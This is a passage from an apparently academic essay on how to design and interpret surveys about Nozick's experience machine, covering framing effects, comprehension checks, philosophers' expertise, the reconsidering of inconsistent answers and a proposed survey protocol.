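After settling what happens to the respondent's family, a researcher still has to describe a device, decide how long people will use it and say whose lives it will change. Replacing the tank with a pill, or a lifetime with an hour, can change the options themselves. Any resulting difference in answers may not be a framing effect in the strict sense, which is a difference that comes from describing the same options in different words.

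### A machine or a pill

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared Nozick's machine with less artificial and less disruptive options. In their machine vignette, which is only a few lines long, the respondent's experiences will be "almost exclusively pleasurable" for the rest of her life, and she will float permanently in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, without being aware of it. In another version, a pill will have the same effect on her experiences. She will take it every day for the rest of her life, and it won't harm her long-term health.

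Twenty-nine percent of respondents accepted the machine, and 53% accepted the pill. A gap of 24 percentage points is easy to detect, but its cause is much harder to identify. A survey with about 65 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the two results shouldn't be compared. The pill changes how a person feels but not what she perceives, so it is more like cocaine than LSD. A woman who took it could attend her father's funeral, know that he is dead and stand beside her real brother, yet enjoy the afternoon. She would have lost what the encyclopedia calls affective appropriateness, meaning feelings that suit the situation. Many people would find that disturbing, but it is different from losing contact with reality, as she would in Nozick's machine.

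It seems right to judge the pill by what people lose, as the objection does, though the distinction between the pill and the tank is less sharp than it looks. Grief is part of how people take in that someone has gone, and a woman who feels none may be bad at comforting her brother. She might therefore lose some contact with reality by taking the pill, but far less than she would in the tank.

The vignettes differ in other ways too. Someone who takes a pill every day can imagine stopping, even if she has been told that she would take it permanently. She still lives with her family and presumably knows that she is taking a pill. She also has an assurance about her health that the machine vignette doesn't include. Any of these differences could have raised acceptance of the pill.

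To separate the device from what it does, a researcher would need four versions:

| | Lifts her mood in the real world | Replaces the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Pill | The experience pill (53% accepted) | A pill that gives her a lifelong, perfectly convincing dream |
| Machine | A clip behind the ear that keeps her cheerful | The tank (29% accepted) |

The two published figures come from opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both device and loss. If the dream pill were about as unpopular as the tank, and the clip about as popular as the experience pill, the device would hardly matter. If people accepted both pills and refused both machines, the device would explain nearly all of the difference. All four versions would need the same assurances about health and the same rule about stopping.

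To study affective appropriateness alone, a researcher could offer two lives inside the machine that contain the same events. In one, the person's feelings suit what happens to her, and in the other they are always pleasant. Neither life has any contact with reality, so a desire for such contact can't explain a preference for the first.

Hindriks and Douven also tested a pill that improves overall functioning. This pill is even further from Nozick's question, because nearly everyone has a reason to take it. A hedonist can expect to enjoy life more if she functions better, and someone who cares about doing and knowing things can expect to do and know more. Accepting the pill therefore doesn't help show which of the two someone is. Making people choose between the two pills would be more informative, since a hedonist who cares only about her own good should take the one that guarantees pleasure.

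In another of their variations, the machine would save the respondent from a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences. Only 26% accepted, which was not significantly different from 29%. This is surprising, because anyone who gives pleasure some weight should find the machine more attractive when the alternative is misery. In De Brigard's prison version, 87% chose to stay in the machine to avoid a bad life outside, although they had been asked to imagine that they were already in it. Perhaps Hindriks and Douven's respondents didn't believe their future would be so bad, or thought they could do something about it. The three-point difference is also too small to interpret, since detecting it reliably would take roughly 3,500 people in each group.

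### Two years, a lifetime or an hour

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's 1989 machine, which has no breaks, isolates the choice between two lives better than his 1974 machine. When Weijers tested the 1974 text, 9% of those who refused, or about six people out of 66, objected to coming out every two years. If all six had accepted a machine without breaks, acceptance would have risen from 16% to 24%. The true effect could be larger, because the breaks may also have deterred people who gave a different reason.

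According to the encyclopedia, this complaint is legitimate, since a hedonist has to count the misery of coming out. But someone who spent fifty years in the machine would have only 24 breaks of ten hours each, or ten days in total, and a hedonist should accept ten bad days for fifty blissful years. A person who refuses because of the breaks may be thinking about what she would learn in them, for example that the daughter she has been raising doesn't exist. In that case she does mind that the experiences are unreal, and a researcher would be wrong to classify her answer as a complaint about the schedule.

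Andreea Ioana Vlad, a philosopher at the University of Bucharest, thinks Nozick's 1974 machine requires people to accept too much too quickly. Vlad's *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* proposes what she considers a fairer test. Users try the machine for an hour or two and can arrange to stay longer. They remember their real lives while inside and can come back as often as they like. The device also looks less disturbing than a tank with electrodes and preserves their dignity.

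Each change addresses a reason for refusing that has little to do with pleasure. Nobody can sample Nozick's machine before committing two years to it. The user can't check on an elderly parent who has decided not to plug in, and she doesn't know what will happen to her possessions while she is away. Vlad also thinks that a user who loses the memory of her life loses part of herself, so the person enjoying the machine would be similar to her but not really her. The encyclopedia treats such worries as imaginative resistance, because Nozick's story implies that the same person continues. Vlad's version avoids the dispute by leaving the user's memory intact.

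Vlad predicts that many more people would accept this machine. She expects them to start with an hour, perhaps as a joke, and then to find real life dull by comparison. They would spend their free time in the machine, hand some of their duties to someone else and see less of their friends. This would make them lonely, so they would keep returning to the machine while telling themselves that they could leave whenever they wanted. Vlad thinks that strong values or reliable support from other people could prevent this.

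This is an argument and not a finding, since Vlad didn't survey anyone. The versions that researchers have tested all involve much longer stays:

| Version | Length of stay | Does the person know she is in a machine? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 text | Life, with a break every two years | Only during breaks | 16% of 79 accepted |
| Hindriks and Douven's short text | Life | No | 29% accepted |
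| Weijers's one-person machine | Life | No | 42% of 140 accepted |
| Vlad's machine | An hour or two, which she can extend | She remembers her real life | Argued for, not tested |

The three tested versions don't show what duration does either, because the respondents and much of the wording changed along with the breaks.

Vlad is probably right about the first hour, but we would learn little from it about what people value. Nozick did not object to some short uses of the machine. Someone who thinks contact with reality is one of the most important things in life can still spend an evening in a machine, just as she can at the cinema, and a hedonist would too. Their answers should differ only when time in the machine starts to crowd out something that only one of them cares about.

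Total time in the machine is a poor measure of what a user gives up. A person who used it for two hours a day over fifty years would spend more than four years in it, twice as long as one of Nozick's two-year programmes. But she could still have breakfast with her children every morning, which she couldn't do during a programme.

Nozick's users forget that they plugged in, so the knowledge can't spoil their pleasure. A user of Vlad's machine keeps her memory, so if she wins a Nobel Prize, she may remember that she has never studied physics. The prize might still be fun, as a film can be moving when we know the characters are invented, but it is unlikely to feel like winning. People may therefore enjoy Vlad's machine less, even though it involves less deception. If more people accepted it than Nozick's, the reason could be the reduced deception or the easy exit, and if fewer did, it could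 be the loss of pleasure.

A survey can separate some of these factors by offering different groups the same machine for an hour, a month, two years or life, and telling half of each group that they would keep their memories. As with the choice to emigrate, it also needs a control scenario without a machine, such as spending the same length of time at a pleasant research station with no contact with home.

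A single vignette can't show whether people would drift from an hour in the machine to most of their waking life, but a researcher can describe where Vlad thinks they would end up and ask about that directly: "After five years, you spend most of your free time in the machine and rarely see your friends. Would you accept this result now?" If most people would try an hour but reject this result, her machine would attract them without offering the life they want. They might still misjudge how likely they are to end up there.

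### A machine for everyone

Legal scholar Brett Frischmann and philosopher Evan Selinger (2020) remove the choice to plug in. Their paper, *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, describes the "Experience Machine n.0", a network of sensors and automated systems that covers the Earth and gives every human being the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost. The reader decides whether to build it.

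Frischmann and Selinger imagine large companies assembling the network over a few decades by connecting systems that already work well on their own. Because the network has to keep costs down, it takes over tasks that people find laborious, including making decisions, learning and getting along with one another. It also shapes what people want and determines what they enjoy. The cheapest way to make billions of people happy may be to lower their expectations until almost anything satisfies them. They accept that the network might instead produce a planet of happy sages, if educated tastes gave enough extra pleasure to cover the cost of teaching them.

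In Nozick's version, a person chooses whether to plug into the machine or stay in the world outside it. The choice concerns only that person's own good, and nobody imposes anything on anyone. None of this is true when the machine is the whole world. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that few people would, on reflection, build such a machine, and think that even a committed hedonist would hesitate to impose that life on others.

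They present this as a way to prompt deliberation and say it is "not a theoretical proof or empirical experiment", so their expectation about what people would choose is a guess. They also deny that majority support would justify building the machine, since people's preferences depend on the technology they grew up with. This matters especially if companies build it slowly, because each generation might be a little more willing than the last. Vlad has the same worry about a single user, whose values may change as she uses the machine.

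When they put the question to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, he disagreed with their conclusion. After some discussion, he replied that he was "a sufficiently hardcore hedonist" to regard democracy as a means and not an end in itself. He thought that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy if we could really imagine it, and that democracy has come nowhere near producing it.

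Singer's reply is about a better machine than the one described. The Experience Machine n.0 makes *humans* happy, whereas he speaks of all sentient beings, which would include farm animals. He also weighs happiness against democracy, which is a moral and political question. Someone could agree with him and still think that contact with reality makes a person's own life go better, because ending so much suffering might be worth losing that contact. The reply does show that a thoughtful person can take the offer seriously after deliberating, so reflection doesn't always lead people to refuse.

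The alternative makes a large difference here too. In a footnote, Frischmann and Selinger concede that the decision would be much harder if the only alternative were the world exactly as it is, because the machine would give billions of people longer and happier lives. They reply that we can build much better worlds than either the current one or the one the machine offers. A survey therefore has to state whether the alternative to the machine is the current world or a better one.

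Frischmann and Selinger go too far when they call building this world "functionally equivalent" to forcing everyone to plug into Nozick's machine. Both are imposed and leave people little say over their lives. But people in the built world, unlike people in the machine, keep much of their contact with other people and things, even though they lose control over what they want and do. They can have real friends, eat real food and learn true things about their planet.

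Frischmann and Selinger consider this difference small because they think many people refuse Nozick's machine mainly out of concern for free will. The surveys so far give that explanation little support. When Weijers changed his wording so that people in the machine only felt as if they made decisions, acceptance hardly changed, though respondents could easily have missed the new wording. A direct test would compare a simulated world in which people make real choices with a real world in which a system makes their choices for them.

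### Telling a framing effect from a change of subject

Whether a new version of the story only reframes the question depends on what the survey is testing. A workable rule is to list every fact that differs between the two versions and check whether any of them is a reason to answer differently, according to any of the views being tested. If none is, a difference in answers too large to be due to chance is a framing effect. Otherwise, the new version asks a different question, and people may have good reason to change their answers.

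The rule has to account for all the views under test because they disagree about which facts matter. A hedonist could dismiss a gap between people's answers about the tank and about an equally pleasant pill as a framing effect, whereas Nozick would call it a sensible response to a real difference. Researchers can't assume that the hedonist is right if the survey is meant to help decide between the two views.

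By this rule, the experience pill poses a different question, because it leaves a person among real people and things, which Nozick counts as a reason to prefer it. The rise from 29% to 53% therefore can't simply be attributed to framing, though framing may explain some of it. Comparing the tank with the lifelong dream pill would show how much, as long as the two were equally pleasant, safe and permanent, because whether the illusion comes from electrodes or a tablet doesn't matter under either hedonism or Nozick's view.

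Hedonism about well-being doesn't settle whether anyone may impose a pleasant life on the whole planet, so the built world raises a different question even for a hedonist. Someone could happily enter Nozick's machine but refuse to build this one because other people haven't agreed to it. Someone else could refuse to plug in because her own life is going well, but build the machine for people whose lives are not. To measure views about well-being, a researcher would have to ask whether people in the built world would have better lives *for them*, and ask separately whether it would be right to build it.

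The chapter also contains a framing test, though Frischmann and Selinger don't present it as one. They first ask readers whether they would build the machine, and later whether maximising happiness would justify "forcing everyone to live a fully determined life". A survey could give two groups the same full description, including the fact that nobody can opt out, and then ask each group a different one of these questions with the same answer options. The word "forcing" would add no new information, but it might well change how many people said yes.

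## Checking whether answers are considered

Respondents who skim past the sentence saying that the machine never breaks, or who doubt it, are choosing about a different machine from the one in the vignette, but their answers are counted with everyone else's. Before drawing conclusions from a percentage, a researcher needs to know how many respondents did this and what they would say if they thought again.

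### Reading, understanding and accepting

Attention checks, like those Weijers used in 2018, identify people who aren't reading. A typical check is an instruction, such as "tick the third box whatever your opinion", hidden in a long paragraph.

Researchers can ask a comprehension question about the story itself, such as how often the machines break down. They then have to decide what to do with people who get it wrong. A sensible approach is to report the results for everyone and then describe what changes when those people are excluded, so that readers can see how far the conclusions depend on them. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) did this in *Preference Discovery*. In their experiment, 646 online workers chose among imaginary fruits and discovered what each was worth to them by trying it. Afterwards, 82.4% correctly answered a question about the task. Excluding the rest changed little,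 though one test lost its statistical significance and another became weakly significant.

Neither check shows that a respondent accepted the story. People can correctly answer "never" to the question about breakdowns while still thinking that every machine breaks eventually. To detect this imaginative resistance, a researcher has to ask about the respondent's own thinking, either directly ("When you chose, did you worry that the machine might break down anyway?") or by asking for a reason and sorting the replies.

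### What Weijers's students wrote

Weijers collected students' written reasons for their choices when he tested Nozick's 1974 story. Of the 66 students who refused the machine, 34%, or about 22 people, gave reasons that showed imaginative resistance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. About 10%, or seven people, gave reasons that Weijers attributed to overactive imagination, which means adding or exaggerating features that the story doesn't have. Eight wrote nothing informative.

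Philosophers also resist the thought experiment's stipulations. Bramble argues that the machine can't supply the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence is too primitive in its language, facial expressions and gestures. The encyclopedia grants that this was true of mid-2010s technology. But Nozick stipulated a machine that gives people the experience of loving someone and being loved, so the limits of real software are irrelevant.

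Weijers's second category is harder to defend. He counted students who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as having overactive imaginations. According to the encyclopedia, this is unfair because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing it. A student who writes "it's unnatural" may be reacting to the electrodes, or she may be making Nozick's point that the machine would confine her to a man-made world, which is the kind of reason the survey is meant to detect.

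Fear of technology may still influence answers. Many respondents will have seen *The Matrix*, in which machines enslave humanity and keep people in a simulation. Someone thinking of the film may refuse the experience machine to avoid being exploited, even though the aliens in Nozick's scenario are friendly.

A one-word answer doesn't show whether a student only disliked the electrodes or shares Nozick's view, but a follow-up question might: "Suppose the machine looked like an ordinary bed and you found it comfortable. Would you still refuse?" This change removes the first reason to refuse but not the second, because the experiences are as artificial as before.

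People may also not know why they reacted as they did, and may make up a written reason afterwards. Weijers acknowledges this weakness in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, but replies that the students' reasons match those that philosophers had predicted, and that students who were influenced by the same things but couldn't say so may partly offset the made-up reasons. The first reply isn't very reassuring, because students could easily make up such predictable reasons.

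Matthew Silverstein goes further, arguing that people who refuse the machine are really pursuing pleasure, because pleasure shapes all our desires. Coding people's written reasons could not test this, since the motive would be unconscious. The encyclopedia calls a weaker version plausible. Just as some people put off going to the dentist although they know they will benefit, some may refuse the machine to avoid the distress of plugging in, even though Nozick told them to disregard that distress.

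### How discarding answers can bias the result

The acceptance rate can depend heavily on whether researchers exclude the answers of people who misunderstood the story. In Weijers's survey, about 29 of the 66 refusers had a flawed reason, if the two kinds of flawed reason didn't overlap.

| Treatment of the 29 refusers | Accepted the machine |
|---|---|
| Count them as refusing | 13 of 79 (16%) |
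| Discard them | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Discard them and the eight uninformative answers | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| Assume that all 29 would have accepted if they had understood | 42 of 79 (53%) |

Discarding the 29 refusals raises acceptance by ten percentage points because the filter is applied only to people who refuse the machine. People who accept it can also misread the story. If Weijers's 13 accepters had flawed reasons as often as the refusers did, and he had discarded those answers too, acceptance would have stayed at about 16%.

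A filter applied to every respondent can still be biased if it has categories only for mistakes that lead people to refuse the machine. Coding rules tend to come from complaints about why people refuse, such as distrust of the technology or worry about dependents. But people may also accept the machine because they mistakenly imagine that they could leave whenever they liked, that their real friends would be inside, or that the alternative is a miserable life.

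The approach in the last row is more honest, because nobody knows what the 29 would have chosen if they had accepted the story. If we take the 13 acceptances at face value, the share who would have accepted is between 16% and 53%. The dispute over "unnatural" also affects the upper limit, which falls to 44% if the seven students with supposedly overactive imaginations had good reasons after all.

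Asking a respondent a follow-up question is better than guessing why she refused. If she wrote that the machine might fail, researchers can ask, "If you were completely certain that it would never fail, would you choose differently?" If she says no, she has another reason for refusing, and her answer should stay in the data.

The researcher should also write the coding rules before seeing the answers, and have two people apply them without knowing what each respondent chose. Raw agreement between the coders is misleading, because two people who each flag 30% of the answers at random will agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders agree on 85% of the answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. That is respectable, but the coders would still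 need to discuss the cases where they disagree, probably including "unnatural".

### Whether philosophers do better

One response to these mistakes, called the expertise defence, is that surveys have been asking the wrong people. As Horvath and Wiegmann describe it in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, philosophers are experts in their field, much as lawyers and mathematicians are in theirs. Mistakes by people without philosophical training therefore tell us little about philosophers' judgements, and anyone who thinks philosophers make the same mistakes has to show it.

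Earlier surveys had found that some people who refuse the experience machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Löhr gave several versions of the story to both philosophers and laypeople, compared each person's answers across the versions, and examined the reasons they gave.

The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers, and the encyclopedia reports that they were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople showed imaginative resistance or overactive imagination. This gap doesn't show that philosophers were more prone to either problem, because reliably detecting a true difference of seven points would take nearly 800 people who chose reality in each group.

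The 46% is probably also too high an estimate of how many philosophers failed to imagine the machine. The encyclopedia's examples of imaginative resistance include the philosopher who could not ignore a husband and son, and another who wrote that a girlfriend would be sad. Neither philosopher expressed doubt about the machine, so they need a clearer question rather than another explanation that it is reliable.

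The inconsistent answers also may not have been mistakes. Someone might refuse the machine for herself because she has a good life, but recommend it to a stranger because she pictures him as unhappy. Löhr replies that the story describes an ordinary person, so anyone who pictures him as unhappy is adding to it. That is fair, but a respondent could still think the machine suits some ordinary people and not others.

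Another possibility is that both answers are sincere. *Philosophical Thought Experiments Elicit Conflicting Intuitions*, a talk by Joshua Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen (announced on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, 2026), takes up the idea that intuitions can conflict within a person as well as between people. Another post on the blog suggests that people often hold intuitions that don't fit together. On this view, a change of wording brings out one of several opinions a respondent already had, rather than changing her answer at random. A survey that allows only one answer would then record only part of what she thinks.

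The best reply to the expertise defence is that it needs evidence about training. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that philosophical training would have to give enough protection against these particular mistakes. Test results have mostly been unfavourable to the defence. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced moral philosophers as much as it influenced other people, even philosophers who knew the cases well.

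Horvath and Wiegmann tested five other effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, Carl can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. Across the five stories, the wording had a significant effect on both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

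Only the laypeople showed a significant effect in the shark story, which Horvath and Wiegmann count as a real advantage for the philosophers. But Wiegmann conceded, in a discussion of the results, that the laypeople's effect would not be significant after correcting for the number of stories tested. Horvath and Wiegmann add that even if the advantage is real, philosophers couldn't have known by reflection alone that they would have it in this story and not in others.

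Defenders of expertise have a good reply in Buckwalter's *Intuition Fail*, which argues that experts in many fields fail in well-documented ways, so mistakes don't prove that someone lacks expertise. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* links expertise with thought experiments to how a person considers them. A philosopher who spends thirty seconds on an online form may not be using the skill at all, just as a chess master may blunder after only glancing at the board.

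Even if that is right, a doctorate is a poor reason to trust an answer given on an online form. Trust should depend on whether the person considered the case carefully, which a researcher can check for any respondent.

Philosophers may also be biased. Textbooks have long presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism, so a philosopher may remember the expected answer before thinking about the question. The encyclopedia adds that most ethical theories disapprove of plugging in. Even a utilitarian who cares only about total happiness should usually stay out, because she could do more good by persuading two other people to plug in than by plugging in herself.

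### What 1,642 philosophers said

The largest set of philosophers' answers comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an international poll of professional philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 13.34% accepted or leaned towards entering the machine, 76.86% accepted or leaned towards not entering, and 9.81% gave another answer. These figures exclude 143 people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic well enough.

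With a sample this large, sampling error is only about 1.6 points either way. The result is also close to the 16% of Weijers's first-year students who accepted the machine, so training doesn't seem to have led philosophers to a very different answer. The two groups could still have had different reasons, and the philosophers' reasons could have been better.

The full question was "Experience machine (would you enter?): yes or no?" Bourget and Chalmers say in *Editors' thoughts* that perhaps they should have asked whether it is *rational* to enter, and that they left readers to fill in the details of the machine. Some philosophers may have pictured the two-year version and others the permanent one, and a hedonist with small children could have answered "no". So the 77% is a good measure of how philosophers react to the name of a famous example, but a much weaker measure of how many think life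 in the machine would be worse for the person living it.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Economists have a similar problem. People's choices between gambles often break rules that seem obviously sensible, and it isn't clear whether the choices or the rules are wrong. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) put this question to the people who had made the choices.

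Researchers gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical retirement investments to choose between, presenting the same investment in several ways. For example, a student might see a gamble in two stages, each with a 50% chance, and later see the same gamble as a single stage with the chances multiplied out. Some students took the risky option in one version and the safe one in the other. The researchers then showed these students both choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same. Students could keep both choices, change either one or swap them, and then explain why.

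Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. Their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. Circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The revisions made the students' choices more consistent, but Benjamin and colleagues found no clear change in how cautious they were on average. Similarly, many people could revise their answers to an experience machine survey without changing the overall percentage who accept.

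One inconsistency was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Some students chose differently in a later gamble depending on whether they had turned down a sure payoff to reach it. They had seen the two cases side by side and had several chances to change their minds, which suggests that the sure payoff really mattered to some of them. If answers to Nozick's story and the reversed scenario still differed after the same procedure, the difference would be much harder to dismiss as status quo bias.

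Students may have revised their answers because they thought they were supposed to. Benjamin and colleagues call this the central limitation of all such methods, and they included several checks. About half of the pairs of answers they showed students were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, but they made 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs consistent, so being asked to reconsider wasn't enough to make them change. Students rarely reported choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted, and they gave this reason more often when they kept an inconsistency (3%) than when they removed one (1%).

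These checks don't remove the worry. Students who gave an inconsistent pair of answers read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, which sounds like a correction. That sentence never appeared above a consistent pair, so the 1.9% doesn't measure how much it pressured students.

The second session gives better evidence. A student who only wanted to make two conflicting choices consistent could have changed either one, and might have changed a different one in each session. But the share of choices that matched across the two sessions rose from 68.1% before reconsidering to 72.2% afterwards. This small increase suggests that some of the students were getting closer to a stable view.

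In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then chose between lotteries. If their choices conflicted with those rules, they could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their lottery choices to fit.

Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in control rules to see whether people would endorse any rule that sounded official. They report in their appendix that 60.0% of participants selected all six standard rules, while 64.5% selected none of the control rules. People were therefore telling the rules apart, although about a third endorsed at least one control rule.

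*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), by Fabian Herweg, Svenja Hippel and colleagues, describes both methods as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Explaining a rule draws attention to it, and a participant who has just endorsed it may be embarrassed to break it. Researchers can guard against this by making it as easy to give up the rule as to change the choice, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did.

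This matters for the experience machine because people's principles often conflict with their reactions to cases. When Weijers asks people without philosophical training whether an event that never affects their experience can make their life go worse, they answer confidently. But their answer often contradicts what they say about someone who is insulted behind his back and never feels any effect. A survey could show respondents their two conflicting answers and record which one they change. If it only invited them to revise their answer about the case to fit the principle, it would produce the theory-driven answers that Nozick warned about.

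### Talking it over

People can also reconsider by discussing the question with others. In the deliberative polls that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of citizens answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. Their opinions often shift.

Discussion could quickly correct some mistakes about the experience machine. If one person says the machine might break, someone else will point out that it can't. Participants may also hear reasons they hadn't thought of from people such as a nurse who has looked after people with dementia or a man who spent his twenties playing online games.

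Group discussion creates social pressure that a questionnaire doesn't. Participants may be reluctant to tell strangers that they would leave the real world for a machine, and a confident speaker can persuade others without giving a good reason. Participants should therefore answer in private before and after the discussion. A comparison group should read the same material alone for the same length of time, so that researchers can tell whether any change came from the discussion or just from thinking longer.

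Studies that use groups also need more participants, because people who influence one another don't give independent answers. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ measures how alike the answers within a group are. With groups of eight and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.7, so 400 participants provide about as much information as 235 people who answered alone.

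### Simulating a future life

Someone might also reconsider after picturing each option more vividly. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, with 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were facing a real decision, such as whether to go to graduate school or take a job. They built each person an animated "digital twin" with an aged version of their face, a clone of their voice and replies from a language model. The twin spoke as the participant thirty years older, looking back on one of the options.

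The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a twin who had taken option A, a twin who had taken option B, both twins, or both plus a third who had taken an option C that the software suggested. Conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

| Twins | Outcome | With twins | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Switched to A | 18.4% (7 of 38) | 8.1% (3 of 37) |
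| A and B | Switched to A or B | 34.2% (13 of 38) | 10.8% (4 of 37) |
| A, B and C | Chose C | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 2.7% (1 of 37) |

Of the people who met only the twin for option B, 15.4% switched to B, also more than in the control group. But the evidence that meeting a single twin makes people more likely to choose its option is weak. The paper gives a p-value of 0.068 for option A, but the counts in the table give about 0.17 on a one-tailed Fisher's exact test. The evidence for the other two differences in the table is stronger, with p-values of about 0.03 on a two-tailed test.

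The twins changed what people chose, but it isn't clear that they helped people choose well. Talking to a twin did not reduce participants' conflict about their decision, or increase their sense of control over it, significantly more than simply thinking about the decision did. The researchers had also designed every twin to describe a life that had turned out well, so a participant who switched after meeting one had heard that life promoted in her own voice, which is different from learning what it would be like.

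The result for option C is also partly built into the design, because the control group was unlikely to choose an option that nobody had suggested. A control group that read a one-sentence description of option C would show whether the twin had any effect beyond suggesting it.

A researcher could use virtual reality to let people sample the pleasures of the experience machine, but not what Nozick thinks they would lose, because life in the machine feels entirely real. The demonstration would therefore make only the benefits vivid. To be fair to both sides, it would also have to show the machine from outside, for example with a daughter visiting her father's tank while he believes he is having dinner with her.

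Delaney and colleagues still give a reason to let people try things. In their experiment, participants who overestimated a fruit's value tried it and learned their mistake, but those who underestimated it often never tried it, so the mistakes that remained were mostly pessimistic. People who refuse the machine might be underestimating its pleasures in the same way. But participants learned everything about a fruit's value from one bite, whereas nobody can learn from an hour in the machine whether it matters that the experiences are unreal.

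### A short protocol

The more useful checks can fit in one survey of about fifteen minutes. The vignette should already specify what would happen to the respondent's family, how happy each life would be and whether she could leave the machine.

1. First answer. The respondent reads the vignette and says which life would be better for her. "Equally good" and "I don't know" are separate options.
2. Check. She answers three questions about the stated facts. If she gets one wrong, she rereads the passage and answers the main question again. The researcher keeps both answers.
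3. Reason. She explains her choice in a sentence or two. If her reason conflicts with the story, she says whether she would choose differently if she were certain that the story was right.
4. Mirrored scenario. She reads that she is already in the machine and can leave. The story describes the same two lives in the same words. Half of the respondents get this version first.
5. Chance to revise. She sees her two answers side by side, whether or not they agree, with a neutral sentence: "You can keep both answers, change one or change both." She says why she kept or changed them.
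6. Confidence. She rates from 0 to 100 how sure she is of her final answers.

An answer counts as a considered preference if the respondent has the facts right, if her choice doesn't depend on denying one of them, and if she stands by it after seeing both versions. The two answers don't have to favour the same life, as long as she can name a difference between the versions that matters to her. These invented respondents all began by refusing the machine:

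| Mirrored scenario | Revision and reason | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the machine | Keeps both: "I want my friends to be real." | Considered preference for reality |
| Stays in the machine | Keeps both: "I'd rather carry on with the life I have." | Considered preference for her present life, real or not |
| Stays in the machine | Now accepts the machine in the first version: "I was just scared of the tank." | Considered preference for the machine |
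| Stays in the machine | Now leaves in the second version: "I thought they should match." | Not yet a considered preference |

The last respondent ends with the same pair of answers as the first, and we can tell the two apart only by her reason. A survey that recorded only final answers would count both as people who value reality.

Low confidence doesn't disqualify an answer. Someone can think carefully about the machine and remain torn, so "I don't know" may be her considered view. Reporting confidence alongside the answers is more useful than dropping everyone below some cut-off.

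To measure pressure to agree, the researcher can tell a random half of respondents that most people are expected to keep their answers, and the other half that most are expected to change them. If 20% revise in the first group and 32% in the second, the hint alone can change the answers of about 12 people in 100, so a similar number of revisions under neutral wording would be weak evidence that people had reconsidered. Another group could reread both stories without seeing their earlier answers, to measure how many people change their answers without being shown an inconsistency.

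Researchers should also ask some respondents again a few weeks later. An answer that has changed was probably not settled. One that hasn't changed may be settled, or the respondent may just have remembered it, so the second survey should describe the same choice in a new story and ask for her reason again.

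## Comparing imagined choices with choices that have consequences

A respondent can understand the vignette, accept what it stipulates and give the same answer a month later, and still be wrong about what she would do if offered a real experience machine. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers can measure how far imagined choices usually differ from real ones, and they can offer people smaller choices between truth and illusion with real money at stake.

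### Imagining a machine and facing one

Basil Smith doubts that any survey can test the experience machine. Someone who really discovered that her life was a simulation would be what he calls a "confronted agent", full of confusion, disbelief and fear. A student filling in a form feels none of this and can't make himself feel it. Smith adds that calm respondents answer as their ideal selves, the people they would like to be. A man who thinks of himself as brave may tick "leave the machine" on a survey, then beg to stay when he faces the real choice.

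In his own surveys, Smith told respondents to imagine being "confronted agents", people who actually face the choice, and warned them that this might be difficult. In his reply to Weijers, he considers the results only slightly better.

Weijers answers that the objection matters mainly to a researcher who wants to predict behaviour. A man who fears flying may correctly predict that he would turn back at the gate, and still think it would be better to visit his sister in Toronto. Nozick and De Brigard wanted to know what people value, and Weijers expects panic to make choices a worse guide to that. He therefore considers it a strength of De Brigard's study that the students were calm and probably reported what they thought they *should* choose.

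Smith replies that Weijers only assumes calm answers are more reliable. Those answers come from the same students filling in the same forms, and calling the students rational doesn't show what their answers reveal. He argues that philosophers need robust intuitions, a term he takes from Kauppinen for intuitions that stay stable as a person considers similar cases under good conditions. A robust intuition is close to a considered preference, and asking respondents to compare two versions of the story and revise their answers partly tests whether an intuition is robust.

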